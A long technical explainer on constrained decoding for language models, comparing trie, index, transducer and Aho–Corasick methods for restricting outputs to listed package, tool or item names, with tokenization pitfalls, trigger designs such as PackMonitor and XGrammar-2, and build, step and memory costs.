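Before starting another branch, the program returns the matcher to its position at the branching point, so that letters from different entries can't combine. The matcher never reports "python", because no entry contains it.

At most ℓ tokens of different lengths can end at one character, so the walk takes O(N·ℓ) work, where N is the number of characters on the list. Building the matcher takes O(V·ℓ) and is needed only once per tokenizer. The total is O((N + V)·ℓ), whereas the work for the index grows with the product of N and V. For the diagnosis codes, the trie's nodes and the vocabulary add up to about 256,000, compared with the 15.8 billion pairs above. Xu and Bouyarmane set ℓ to 4 in their worked estimates, which is too low for a maximum because their example token "medical" has seven letters. This does not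 affect the ratio between the two totals, which does not depend on ℓ.

The method works on the trie but not directly on the merged automaton. Each trie node has only one path back to the root, so "two characters back" means a single node. In the merged automaton, states 10 and 11 both lead to state 12, so "one character back" from state 12 could mean either one. To get the smaller automaton, a program can compute the masks on the trie and merge afterwards, since nodes with the same possible endings always have the same mask.

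The single pass is the new part of Xu and Bouyarmane's work. The 2023 index and the 2024 composition had already addressed how to align tokens with characters, although Xu and Bouyarmane write that, to their knowledge, earlier research on constrained decoding had not.

The five methods compare as follows:

| Method | Work before decoding | Work at each step | Main data in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
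| Token trie | tokenizing the list, about O(N) | read the children of one node | one node per distinct beginning, counted in tokens |
| State-to-token index | up to O(S·V·ℓ) | one lookup | an allowed set for every state |
| Composition with a transducer | up to O(S·V·ℓ), usually far less | read the labels leaving one state | an automaton with at most S·V transitions |
| Joint walk | O(N + V·ℓ) for a trie of the list and one of the vocabulary | up to O(V·ℓ), usually far less | the list automaton and the vocabulary trie |
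| Aho–Corasick matching | O((N + V)·ℓ) | one lookup | an allowed set for every node of the list's trie |

For the same list and vocabulary, the last four methods produce identical allowed sets if the program handles the special cases below the same way, so the choice among them affects speed and memory but not the model's output. A token trie's sets can be smaller.

### Tokens that run past the end of a name

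A token overshoots when its characters continue past the end of an entry, as "python" does after "num" if the entry is "numpy". All five methods compare the token with the whole list and exclude it unless it fits another entry. After "num", the mask allows "pydoc", which runs past the end of "numpy" but completes "numpydoc".

When the name is part of a longer text, some tokens that run past its end are legitimate. Vocabularies contain tokens that join letters or quotation marks to the punctuation after them. Koo and colleagues found single tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models that combine a full stop, a quotation mark, a bracket and a comma. If a vocabulary has a token for "py" followed by a line break, an automaton built only from the list rejects it, because no entry contains a line break. The model must then write "py" and the line break as separate tokens.

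Koo and colleagues use invented numbers to show how forbidding tokens that cross the end of a name can change a model's output. The model must write either foo(123) or bar(456), and it can split each call into tokens in two ways. Its most probable output, with a score of 0.4, is foo(123) written with the token `o(1`. With a token boundary right after the name, bar(456) scores 0.3 and foo(123) scores 0.2. If a program forbids tokens that cross that boundary, the best remaining output is bar(456).

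Including the delimiter in the automaton solves this problem. For a "pip install" command, a developer adds a state and transitions to it from accepting states 5 and 8 on a space or a line break. The token for "py" plus a line break is then in the allowed sets of states 3 and 12, and any of the character-based methods will find it.

Tokens that carry text beyond the delimiter are harder to handle. Arjmandi points out that their validity depends on what the surrounding text permits next, which the position inside the name does not determine. A mask stored for that position can therefore be wrong in some contexts. GRID stores masks for the tokens it can decide from the position alone and checks tokens that cross the delimiter against the full grammar at every step.

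### Leading spaces and bytes

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " num" and "num" are different tokens. After "pip install", the next token usually includes the space. A constraint that starts only after the space forces the space to be a separate token, which is an unusual split. If the constraint starts right after "install", the automaton must read a space first. This takes one additional state before state 0, and " num" then leads from that new state straight to state 3.

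Vocabulary files often represent a space with a stand-in character. Arjmandi converts these characters back into ordinary spaces before building the trie. Without this conversion, " num" matches nothing on the list, and the mask blocks the most common way to begin the name.

Letters outside the basic Latin alphabet cause a similar problem. The "ü" in Zürich takes two bytes in UTF-8, the standard text encoding, and a token can end between them. An automaton that reads whole letters has no state for half a letter. Xu and Bouyarmane avoid this by representing both the list and the tokens as bytes.

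Two tokens can also have the same spelling. Some vocabularies have fallback tokens for single bytes as well as ordinary ones, so "n" may appear twice with different IDs. Where "n" is valid, the mask must allow both. A program that stores only one ID for each spelling may block the token the model normally uses.

### Entries that the vocabulary cannot spell

Suppose the toy vocabulary had neither "5" nor "h5". State 11 would still count as live, because the characters "5py" lead from it to an accepting state. The index, the joint walk and the Aho–Corasick method would therefore allow "h" at the start. But no token would lead out of state 11, so a model that chose "h" would reach the kind of dead end that trimming was meant to prevent.

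Composition makes the problem easy to fix. No sequence of tokens spells h5py, so the token automaton has no path for it, and trimming that automaton removes the transition for "h". With the other methods, a program can run the same backward pass over token transitions instead of characters. Both fixes drop h5py from the list without an error message, so a user who asks for it gets a different package. It's better to check, when building the automaton, that the vocabulary can spell every entry. A vocabulary that includes every byte should pass this check.

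### Several ways to split one string

A character automaton accepts an entry however the model splits it into tokens. In the toy vocabulary, there are ten ways to split numpydoc, from num + pydoc to eight single letters. All ten produce the same text, but each is a different input to the model because it receives tokens, not text.

Cognetta and Okazaki argue that this can harm the output. Models are trained almost entirely on text in the tokenizer's own split, which they call canonical. In their example, a constraint allows only the word "racecar", whose canonical split is race + car. The model's probabilities don't take the constraint into account, so at the first step the token "r" may get a high probability, perhaps as the start of a different word. If "r" is chosen, the mask then allows only tokens that continue "racecar", and the model may complete it with "a", "ce" and "car". The word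 is correct, but this split appeared rarely or never in training, so the model's probabilities for the text that follows may be very different from those after the canonical split.

Cognetta and Okazaki reject periodically turning the output back into text and tokenizing it again, because the model would have to process the whole context again, which is slow. Retokenizing also comes too late for tokens that the model chose while the split was unusual.

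One proposal is an automaton that accepts only canonical splits of a string into tokens. For tokenizers that always take the longest matching token, this needs a transducer with the same kind of failure links as the Aho–Corasick matcher. *Tutorial* (2025), a guide to the OpenFst library for automata, includes a working version.

Many current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) instead, which starts from single characters and merges neighboring pieces according to a ranked list of pairs. With the ranking t+o, g+y, l+o, p+o, lo+gy, the word "topology" becomes to + po + logy, and g+y at the end of the word is merged before l+o and p+o in the middle. An automaton reads from left to right, so it's not obvious that one can reproduce this order. Cognetta and Okazaki build a three-state transducer for each merge and apply them in order of rank. A simple estimate gives 3ⁿ states for n merges, which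 would be impractical for a tokenizer with tens of thousands of merges, but they prove that the actual size is polynomial.

*Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* (2026) cites a simpler test for BPE, in which a sequence of tokens is canonical exactly when every pair of neighboring tokens is. A program could then enforce canonical splits by storing only the last token. The result requires that every token in the vocabulary is itself canonical and that nothing divides the text before merging starts. Many tokenizers divide text into words first, so the test does not apply to them unchanged.

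Koo and colleagues warn against restricting how the model splits text, and Cognetta and Okazaki want to restrict it, but the two positions are compatible. In the foo and bar example, the harm came from forbidding the model's most probable split in order to respect the boundaries of a programming language. A rule that follows the tokenizer's own boundaries would normally keep that split.

Xu and Bouyarmane tested whether non-canonical splits occur in practice. They ran Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding on a tool-selection task, using lists of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 made-up tool names and 100 samples per list. They compared their character trie, which allows every split, with a token trie in the style of GENRE, which allows only the canonical one. All 400 pairs of outputs had identical tokens. They conclude that the model's logits favor canonical splits strongly enough that the others hardly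 matter, but note that this is not guaranteed in the worst case.

The test covers the easiest conditions, though. The tool names consist of common words such as "get" and "user", and greedy decoding always picks the most probable allowed token, while random sampling sometimes picks a less probable one. The model also seldom needed the mask, since between 84% and 98% of its answers to the same task were valid without any constraint. Unusual splits seem most likely when the mask removes the model's first choice and a short fragment such as "p" is the most probable token left. A test on requests for unlisted names would measure that risk more directly. A developer who needs to rule out unusual splits can add Cognetta and Okazaki's transducer to the character trie without changing the trie.

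## Applying the constraint only where a listed name is due

If a mask built from a list of package names covers the whole reply, the model can write only one name from the list and then stop. The reply cannot open with "You can install". This works when the whole answer is a single label, such as the category of a customer's message. But an assistant that recommends a package also has to explain the choice and write code, so Liu and colleagues rule out masking the whole reply.

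Other constraints cause the same problem when they cover too much. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes what happens when an agent's whole output must be JSON. Some agents call tools using tags that don't fit the JSON format, so the mask blocks the tags and the model cannot call any tool.

A reply that mixes listed names with other text needs a trigger, a rule that detects when a listed name is about to begin, starts the automaton, and lifts the constraint when the name is complete. If the trigger misses a name, the model can generate one that isn't on the list. If it fires in the wrong place, it forces a package name into the middle of a sentence.

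### How PackMonitor finds package names

PackMonitor runs a parser alongside the model. The parser reads each token as it appears and tracks which part of the reply the model is in, using this grammar:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Reply} &\to (\text{Prose} \mid \text{Code})^* \\
\text{Code} &\to (\text{InstallLine} \mid \text{OtherLine})^* \\
\text{InstallLine} &\to \text{"pip install"} \;\; \text{Names} \;\; \text{line break} \\
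\text{Names} &\to \text{Name} \; (\text{Name})^* \\
\text{Name} &\to p_1 \mid p_2 \mid \dots \mid p_N
\end{aligned}
$$

An arrow means "consists of", a bar means "or", and a star means any number of repetitions, including none. A reply is a sequence of prose and code blocks, and the parser recognizes a code block by the three backticks that open and close it. Each line in a code block is either an install command or something else. The strings p₁ to p_N are the entries on the list, and the automaton enforces the last rule.

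The constraint is off while the model writes prose or other code, so every token is available. It switches on once the parser has read "pip install" and stays on until the end of the line. The parser never forces the model to write an install command.

Suppose the model answers a question with a sentence, a code block containing "pip install numpy scipy", and another sentence. This example adds four tokens to the toy vocabulary: a space, a line break, and " num" and " sci" with leading spaces. It uses the states of the merged automaton, plus one for reading the space after "install".

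| Token or text just written | Where the parser is | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| "Both packages are on PyPI:" | prose | any |
| three backticks and "bash" | code block | any |
| "pip install" | names, before the first space | space, " num", " sci" |
| " num" | names, state 3 | p, py, pydoc |
| "py" | names, state 5 | d, doc, space, line break, " num", " sci" |
| " sci" | names, state 12 | p, py |
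| "py" | names, state 8 | space, line break, " num", " sci" |
| line break | code block | any |
| three backticks | prose | any |

The token " sci" ends one name and begins the next. Its space is allowed because "numpy" is complete, and its letters then lead from the start state to state 12. For this to work, every accepting state needs a transition on the space back to the start state. These transitions let the automaton handle any number of names in one command.

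A space leads to state 0, where the grammar requires another name and does not allow a line break. A model that writes a stray space at the end of the command would then have to add another package. An implementation can avoid this by also allowing a line break after a space if the command already contains a name.

Constraints on how a line may end could affect how many packages a model recommends. In Liu and colleagues' main test, the number fell by 2 to 11% with PackMonitor for four of the five models, but rose from 1,004 to 1,514 for CodeLlama. The number would rise if the mask blocked the tokens a model would otherwise use to end the line and the model wrote another name instead, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

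The parser seems not to affect the model's output outside install commands. Each of the five models solved exactly the same share of problems on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, with and without PackMonitor. The tasks ask for function bodies and give the model little reason to write an install command, so the test shows that the constraint stays off in ordinary code. It does not measure the constraint's effect on replies where it switches on.

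### Names and commands the parser does not handle

The grammar leaves out many places where package names appear. Liu and colleagues evaluated only chat replies with "pip install" commands. They say they did not cover requirements files, Dockerfiles, the configuration files of automated build systems, or complete coding-agent workflows.

A requirements file lists one package per line without any command, so the parser treats each line as ordinary code and the model can write an invented name such as "google-protobuf". When the user runs "pip install -r requirements.txt", pip reads that name from the file. A Dockerfile does contain install commands, but usually as "RUN pip install numpy", and the published rule only matches lines that begin with "pip install". The rule also misses "python -m pip install" and "pip3 install". Searching for "pip install" anywhere in a line would catch the Dockerfile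 command and the "python -m" form but still miss "pip3 install".

Install commands can also appear inside a sentence, where the grammar treats them as prose. According to its PyPI page, one dependency checker scans README files and instruction files for coding agents, including commands in the middle of a sentence, because someone may copy and run a command before the package name reaches any requirements file. Extending PackMonitor to prose would cover these cases, but it would also constrain text that isn't a command. In "pip install fails behind a proxy", the mask would require a listed package name in place of "fails".

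The parser also treats import statements as ordinary code. Djire and colleagues count invented imports as package hallucinations, so a reply that passes PackMonitor can still contain a hallucination by their definition. The list of PyPI names would be the wrong constraint for imports, because import names often differ from package names (the package "protobuf" is imported as "google.protobuf"), and a program may also import the user's own files. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) instead checks imports after the model has finished. It extracts the top-level import names, drops the standard library, and looks up the rest on PyPI. A lookup can flag a suspicious import for review, whereas a mask would have to forbid it.

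In other cases the constraint switches on but rejects a valid command. The grammar allows only a space or a line break after a name, so the model cannot request a particular version by writing "numpy==1.26.4". Suppose that after "numpy" the model gives "==" a probability of 80%, the line break 6%, "doc" 2% and " sci" 2%, and the rest to other disallowed tokens. After masking, the line break has 60%, and "doc" and " sci" have 20% each. The user usually gets numpy without the requested version, but one time in five the command installs numpydoc instead. A parser that follows the published grammar literally also blocks options such as "--upgrade", quotation marks around a name, and the "-r" that precedes the name of a requirements file.

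A developer can fix the version problem by letting accepting states also read a comparison sign followed by a version number. A pattern for version numbers ensures only that the version has the right form. To guarantee that the version exists, the program needs a list of releases for each package and must select that package's list when the name ends.

Liu and colleagues argue that the approach extends in principle to "conda install" and "npm install" with the package lists for those ecosystems. Each installer also needs its own rules for where a name starts and ends. For example, a bare "npm install" is a complete command that installs the packages the project already lists, so the trigger has to allow a line break immediately after it. An npm name can also be followed by "@" and a version.

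### What the guarantee covers

PackMonitor's guarantee applies only to names that the model completes under the constraint. A reply can still recommend a nonexistent package in its first paragraph, install a real one in the code block, and import a nonexistent module below it. The zero rate of invented names that Liu and colleagues measured therefore applies only to the install commands they monitored.

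A guarantee for the whole reply needs a further condition: the trigger must cover every place where a listed name can appear. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, state this condition formally for programs. Their system marks each position where code refers to something that must already exist, such as a database column or a variable, and fills it with the names available at that point. When the model declares a new variable, the system adds it to the list for later positions. They prove that the output contains no undefined name if three conditions hold:

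- The grammar marks every position where a reference can occur.
- Each marked position has at least one candidate.
- Every candidate really exists in the current environment.

In one test, where the model could write any identifier as a column name, all 90 database queries referred to a column that did not exist. Restricting those positions to the database's own columns made such references impossible, though the model could still choose the wrong column. When a position has no candidates, the system falls back to a looser grammar, which does not guarantee that the name exists.

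A decoder can tell where a listed name is due more easily in a database query than in a chat reply, because a query has a grammar that shows where column names go and free prose doesn't. For a coding assistant, it is more realistic to constrain package names only in install commands and check the rest after the model has finished.

### Triggers based on tags

A trigger is more reliable when the model marks the start of a name in a fixed way. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a general mechanism of this kind, TagDispatch, for models that switch between free text and tool calls. The developer pairs each tag with a grammar and supplies strings that end the process. The engine starts in a free mode, where it accepts any text and uses an Aho–Corasick automaton to detect all the tags at once. When a tag is complete, the engine applies the matching grammar, then returns to free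 mode once that grammar has finished. XGrammar-2 is available in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models.

In their example, the tag contains the word "function" and the tool's name, get_weather, and must be followed by a JSON object with that tool's arguments. The grammar guarantees well-formed arguments but does not constrain the tag. If the model misspells the tool's name, the text matches no tag, and free mode accepts it as ordinary writing. A developer who wants to guarantee a valid name can end the tag just before it and put the list of tools at the start of the grammar, so that the constraint also covers the choice of tool.

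### A listed field inside a JSON object

When the whole output must be a JSON object, the grammar determines where a name begins. For example, the object might have a "package" field that must contain a listed name and a "reason" field for free text. A general grammar engine handles the braces, field names and punctuation. When it reaches the opening quotation mark of the "package" value, it passes control to the trie. After a complete entry, the trie allows the closing quotation mark, and the grammar engine continues with the comma and the next field.

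Xu and Bouyarmane use this division of labor for what they call mixed schemas. Each field with a fixed list of values gets its own trie, and XGrammar handles the rest. For a schema with a 1,000-name tool field, preparing the constraint took 33 milliseconds, compared with 75 for XGrammar alone. With a field of 5,000 entries, the times were 37 and 150 milliseconds. For mixed schemas, they measured only this preparation time, not how quickly a server could answer requests.

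The grammar requires every "package" value to come from the trie, so a program that reads only that field won't receive an invented name. The "reason" field isn't restricted to the trie, so the model can still recommend a package there that doesn't exist, and a person reading the explanation may see it.

### Free reasoning before a constrained answer

Many models answer better if they can first reason in free text. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that starts decoding in an extra state, numbered −1, where no constraint applies. When the model writes a designated trigger token, the program moves to state 0 of an ordinary automaton and applies the mask at every step from then on. In the simplest example, the automaton accepts only "Yes." or "No.". Xu and Bouyarmane similarly applied a trie only to the final answer when choosing among intent labels, and for one model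 this gave the best accuracy on all four of their test sets.

Starting the constraint at a trigger token works only if the token appears at the right moment. If the model never writes it, the reply ends without a constrained answer. A program can prevent this by inserting the token itself when the model tries to stop or the reasoning reaches a length limit. If the model writes the token during its reasoning, the constraint starts too early, which is less likely with a token that isn't used in ordinary text.

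### Constraints built from an API specification

A call to a web service contains several listed names that depend on each other. It starts with an HTTP method, such as GET for reading data or POST for sending it, followed by an address and then parameters. Most services describe every valid call in a machine-readable OpenAPI specification. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) automatically convert these specifications into regular expressions for JavaScript code that uses the Axios library.

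The constraint narrows as the model writes. One of the calls in the specification for Instagram retrieves recent posts with a given tag:

1. After the model writes "axios.get(", the constraint allows only addresses that accept GET requests.
2. Once the address for recent tagged posts is complete, it allows only that call's parameters, among them "count" and "min_tag_id".
3. After "count", it allows only a number or a variable.

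The expressions also prevent the model from writing the same parameter twice or closing the list while a required one is missing. The tag in the address can be any text, so a pattern constrains it instead of a list.

Each rule has a start condition, a body that describes the permitted text, and a stop condition. One rule switches on after "axios." and allows only the methods that the service supports. This leads the model into the other rules, so it cannot bypass the constraint by choosing an unsupported method. PackMonitor has no such rule, because its constraint starts only after the model writes an install command in the expected form.

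In tests with 23 open models, the constrained calls never used an address, method or parameter that was not in the specification, but many were still wrong for the task. On a set of 395 artificial tasks, when the model had to choose the address itself, an average of 28% of the constrained calls were correct.

The triggers are text patterns and can misfire, as Maninger and colleagues acknowledge. The characters "axios." in a comment can switch the constraint on, and a closing bracket and semicolon inside a nested expression can switch it off too early. The constraint also acts only within the call. If the code passes a variable as a parameter, the model chose its value earlier, without a mask, before the program could determine how the code would use it. The constraint also has no effect when the model uses a different library, since "axios." never appears.

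## What the masks cost to build and apply

A constraint adds work in four places. First, a program builds the automaton, and some methods also compute every state's mask at this stage. Second, at every generation step, the program computes the set of allowed tokens for each request. Third, it applies the mask to the logits. Fourth, it has to coordinate with the server. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and the automaton usually runs on the ordinary processor (CPU), so masks have to move between them without leaving either one idle.

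Published speed figures often cover only part of the time spent building and applying masks. That time is best compared with the length of a forward pass, in which the model computes the logits for the next token. Xu and Bouyarmane put a forward pass at about 10 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, so work that takes microseconds matters only if the server repeats it many times per pass.

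### Building the automaton

Early software was slow to compile constraints. Koo and colleagues reported in 2024 that their composition method compiled them about 7,000 times faster than Willard and Louf's indexing method. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because current engines can compile a constraint for a list of 1,000 names in a fraction of a second.

Xu and Bouyarmane timed their own trie, XGrammar and LLGuidance on lists of tool names with Qwen3-8B's vocabulary of 151,000 tokens. They compute every mask for the trie in advance by Aho–Corasick matching. LLGuidance, an open-source engine, postpones most of its preparation until the model is writing.

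| Entries | Trie with masks | XGrammar | LLGuidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 ms | 3 ms | 1 ms |
| 100 | 31 ms | 15 ms | 1 ms |
| 1,000 | 33 ms | 75 ms | 3 ms |
| 5,000 | 37 ms | 150 ms | 11 ms |
| 10,000 | 40 ms | 239 ms | 24 ms |
| 100,000 | 67 ms | 2,700 ms | not reported |

The trie's build time barely changes from list to list because about 30 milliseconds of it goes into the vocabulary matcher, which is the same for every list. A server can keep that matcher in memory, and each new list then typically takes less than 5 milliseconds. XGrammar builds faster than the trie for lists of up to about 300 entries and more slowly for longer ones.

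The crossing point depends on the vocabulary, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger matcher. For 1,000 entries, the trie built 6.4 times as fast as XGrammar with Mistral 7B's 32,000 tokens but only 1.2 times as fast with Gemma 3's 262,000. A token trie needs no matcher and took 4.5 milliseconds to build for 100 names. Its build time grows with the list, reaching 37 milliseconds for 1,000 names and 369 for 10,000.

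The trie's flat curve is more reliable than the exact ratios to XGrammar. In a separate test, with the tokenizer's data already in memory, XGrammar took 246 milliseconds for 1,000 names and 1,207 for 10,000, which is three to five times the figures in the table. The published recipe for the tool names combines ten services, ten actions and ten resources, with some names leaving out the service. It can produce at most 1,100 different names, so the larger lists must have been made some other way.

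Estimates based on counting operations are even less reliable. Xu and Bouyarmane calculate that a general engine would need 25 to 50 seconds to compile 2,000 tool names, but in their own timings above, XGrammar took 150 milliseconds for a list more than twice as long.

Package lists are larger. Liu and colleagues timed the construction of PackMonitor's automaton, which does not include any masks, and the loading of a finished automaton from a saved copy:

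| Entries | Build | Load a saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.021 s | 0.002 s |
| 70,000 | 0.265 s | 0.020 s |
| 700,000 | 4.407 s | 0.083 s |
| 3,000,000 | 21.121 s | 0.247 s |

The build takes 3 microseconds per name for the smallest list and 7 for the largest, so build time grows slightly faster than the list. A four-second build is fine once a day but far too slow before every reply.

### One request, then 128

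At each step, the trie looks up a stored mask, XGrammar computes part of the mask from its current state, and LLGuidance walks through the vocabulary. For 1,000 names, Xu and Bouyarmane measured 0.65 microseconds for the trie, 5.8 for XGrammar and 85 for LLGuidance. Across lists of 10 to 10,000 entries, the trie's time stays the same, while XGrammar's ranges from 5.4 to 9.5 microseconds and LLGuidance's from 73 to 141.

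Applying the mask takes about 31 microseconds with any of the three, because the program has to process one logit for each of the 151,000 tokens. For a single request, the added time per step is therefore:

- 0.65 + 31 ≈ 32 microseconds for the trie, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond forward pass
- 5.8 + 31 ≈ 37 microseconds for XGrammar, or 0.4%
- 85 + 31 = 116 microseconds for LLGuidance, or 1.2%

With 1,000 names, the trie saves about 84 microseconds per step over LLGuidance, which nobody waiting for a single answer would notice, so the build time matters more. The trie takes 30 milliseconds longer to build, so it becomes faster overall only after around 356 steps, or about 70 answers at five tokens per name. LLGuidance is faster for a list that a program uses once and discards, and Xu and Bouyarmane recommend it for such lists when they have fewer than 500 entries.

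Servers usually group requests into a batch, and the GPU computes the logits for the whole batch in one forward pass. Each request is at a different point in its own output, so the CPU has to find an allowed set for each one. The second column below shows the single-request times multiplied by 128, and the third shows what Xu and Bouyarmane measured.

| Method | 128 × time for one request | Measured for a batch of 128 | Measured time as share of a 10 ms pass |
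|---|---|---|---|
| Trie | 83 µs | 10 µs | 0.1% |
| XGrammar | 742 µs | 783 µs | 7.8% |
| LLGuidance | 10,880 µs | 3,716 µs | 37% |

The two columns give the same ranking, but their figures agree only for XGrammar. The trie's 10 microseconds match a different measurement in the same paper, 0.08 microseconds for the lookup alone, which excludes the time spent calling the program from Python and copying the mask. A real server spends that time too, so 83 microseconds, or 0.8% of the pass, is the safer figure. LLGuidance took about 29 microseconds per request in the batch test and 85 in the single-request test, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

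The batch figures also exclude the 31 microseconds for applying each mask. Applying 128 masks one after another would take 4 milliseconds, several times the difference between the trie and XGrammar. A server can avoid this by applying all the masks in one GPU operation.

The percentages assume that the GPU sits idle while the CPU computes masks, but the two can work at the same time. The automaton's next state is known as soon as the model chooses a token, so the CPU can compute the next mask during the next forward pass. A mask that is ready within the 10 milliseconds adds to the step only the time needed to move and apply it.

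### Why the 29-fold speedup belongs to one server

Xu and Bouyarmane compared the trie with XGrammar inside the serving program vLLM. With a list of 1,000 names and a batch of 256, vLLM answered 219 requests a second with the trie and 7.5 with XGrammar, a 29-fold difference. They attribute the difference partly to the trie's faster masks and partly to how each method connects to vLLM. The trie's masks are computed in advance, so a small function can pass them to the server. XGrammar goes through vLLM's own pipeline for constrained output, which compiles a grammar for each request, does bookkeeping for each automaton and adds scheduling work.

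The trie's faster masks add almost nothing to throughput. An answer takes 3.2 tokens on average, so XGrammar's masks take about 16 microseconds longer per request than the trie's. At 219 requests a second, the server spends 4.6 milliseconds on each request. If the server could handle XGrammar's masks the same way as the trie's, using them instead would lower throughput by less than half a percent.

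The rest must come from the pipeline. With one request at a time, the XGrammar route took about 117 milliseconds longer per request than the trie. At the largest batch, vLLM finished one XGrammar request every 133 milliseconds, and batches larger than 32 brought almost no improvement. This pattern would be expected if each request needed a fixed amount of work that the server did one request at a time. That work could be recompiling the same 1,000-name grammar for each request, which took 75 to 246 milliseconds in Xu and Bouyarmane's measurements. If so, keeping the compiled grammar in memory would remove most of the gap.

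Xu and Bouyarmane warn that the factor applies only to vLLM. They did not test throughput on SGLang, which also uses XGrammar, or on NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, which has its own software for constraints. They used version 0.1.11 of XGrammar, and XGrammar-2 has since appeared.

XGrammar's automaton can also supply stored masks. With a mask stored for each of its 6,786 states, a lookup took 0.08 microseconds, the same as with the trie. Extracting the masks took 6.5 seconds, compared with 33 milliseconds for the trie, because XGrammar has no function for extracting them in bulk.

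In the same test, the trie also beat vLLM running without any constraint, which handled 104 requests a second. Constrained answers stop as soon as the name is complete, after 3.2 tokens, while unconstrained answers ran to 8.7. The unconstrained server still generated more tokens per second, about 900 against 700. Part of that difference comes from reading the prompt, which takes the same time however long the answer is.

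### Memory

Stored masks take little space if the program keeps them as lists of allowed token numbers. Xu and Bouyarmane estimate 120 kilobytes for 1,000 names, 0.9 megabytes for 10,000 and 8 megabytes for 100,000. The trie for 100,000 names has about 907,000 nodes, each listing an average of 2.3 allowed tokens at four bytes per token. Full masks, with one bit for each of the 151,000 tokens, would take about 19 kilobytes per node, or 17 gigabytes in total, so a program should expand a list into a full mask only when the model reaches that node.

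The vocabulary matcher is much larger than the masks. It needs about 150 megabytes for Gemma 3's vocabulary, but all lists for the same model can share it.

Xu and Bouyarmane compare the trie's 0.9 megabytes with 200 megabytes for an uncompressed transition table, which reserves a cell for each combination of state and possible byte. Real engines compress such tables. When Xu and Bouyarmane measured actual memory use for 10,000 names, XGrammar added 9.6 megabytes and the trie added 2.2.

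### Why PackMonitor adds tenths of a second

Liu and colleagues measured whole replies from five models on prompts designed to provoke invented package names, using their full copy of PyPI as the list of valid names.

| Model | Unconstrained | PackMonitor | Ratio | Without saved automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 1.98 s | 2.24 s | 1.13 | 5.92 s |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.43 s | 3.01 s | 1.24 | 6.82 s |
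| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.80 s | 0.86 s | 1.07 | 5.01 s |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.90 s | 1.15 s | 1.28 | 5.31 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.53 s | 1.65 s | 1.08 | 6.15 s |

The paper reports an added time of 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per reply, but its own table lists 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama, so the upper end of that range is too low.

The last column shows how much time caching saves. When PackMonitor rebuilt the automaton for every reply, each reply took 3.9 to 4.6 seconds longer than an unconstrained one, which matches the 4.4 seconds the build takes on its own. Saving the automaton and loading it removed nearly all of the extra time.

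The remaining time is still thousands of times longer than the microseconds in the trie measurements, and several steps contribute to it. Loading the saved automaton takes 83 milliseconds, and Liu and colleagues describe PackMonitor as doing this for each request. A server could avoid this by keeping the automaton in memory. PackMonitor also computes each mask when the model reaches the state, and they say this kind of check takes anywhere from microseconds to a few milliseconds. A parser also reads every token of the reply, including the prose.

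Differences in the replies also affect the time taken. The models sampled tokens at random, so reply length varies between runs, and one extra sentence takes longer than hundreds of masks. CodeLlama also recommended about half a package more per reply with the constraint. At five tokens a name and 20 milliseconds a token, that would explain only about 0.05 of its 0.58 seconds. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so the source of the rest is unclear.

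The timings are noisy enough that small differences mean little. Qwen2.5-Coder's overhead of 0.06 seconds is less than the time to load the automaton once. When Liu and colleagues had the same model check its own answers, replies took 1.75 times as long as normal. When they also added retrieved package information, which meant more work, replies took only 1.32 times as long.

Across the five models, retrieval multiplied the reply time by 1.10 to 1.70, self-checking by 1.05 to 1.94, and the two together by 1.32 to 2.65. PackMonitor was the fastest of the four methods on three models, but self-checking was slightly faster than PackMonitor on the two Llama models.

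### Millions of entries on an accelerator

Some recommendation systems use a language model to choose from a catalogue of videos or products. Each item has an identifier made of a few special tokens, and the model recommends an item by writing its identifier. The list of valid identifiers can have tens of millions of entries.

These systems use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs, called beams, and extends all of them at every step. A request with 70 beams needs 70 masks per step. If the CPU builds the masks, the accelerator running the model has to send it the beams, wait, and read the masks back.

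Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, describe STATIC, a system that keeps the trie on the accelerator and is in use at YouTube. It stores the trie in three plain arrays. For the token trie of the four packages, number the root 0, "num" 1, "sci" 2, "h5" 3, and the finished entries numpy, numpydoc, scipy and h5py 4 to 7. The arrays are then:

- Start positions: 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7
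- Tokens: num, sci, h5, py, pydoc, py, py
- Next nodes: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

To find what may follow "num", the program reads the start positions of nodes 1 and 2, which are 3 and 5. The tokens for node 1 are therefore at positions 3 and 4 of the token array, counting from zero. These tokens are "py" and "pydoc", and the same positions in the last array give the next nodes, 4 and 5. The program never follows a chain of pointers through memory, which is slow on accelerators.

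Accelerators also run best when every operation has a fixed size, but nodes have different numbers of children. For every node, STATIC therefore reads as many positions as the widest node at the same depth needs, then discards the surplus. After "sci", it reads positions 5 and 6, finds "py" twice, and drops the second because it belongs to "h5". For the first two levels, where nodes have the most children, it uses a table of all token pairs instead.

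In the YouTube test, the list contained about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days. Each video's identifier had eight tokens from a set of 2,048. A model with 3 billion parameters ran on TPUs, Google's accelerator chips, with two requests per chip and 70 beams per request. A step without constraints took about 13 milliseconds.

| Method | Added time per step | Enforces the list exactly |
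|---|---|---|
| Binary search in a sorted list, all tokens | 34.1 ms | yes |
| Trie on the CPU | 31.3 ms | yes |
| Hash table of valid beginnings | 12.3 ms | no, accepts 2.1% of invalid ones |
| Binary search, 50 most probable tokens only | 1.56 ms | no, can miss valid tokens |
| STATIC | 0.033 ms | yes |

STATIC added 0.25% to the step time. Its 948x speedup over the CPU trie is due as much to the slow baseline as to STATIC, because the trie used Python dictionaries and the TPU had to stop and wait for it at every step.

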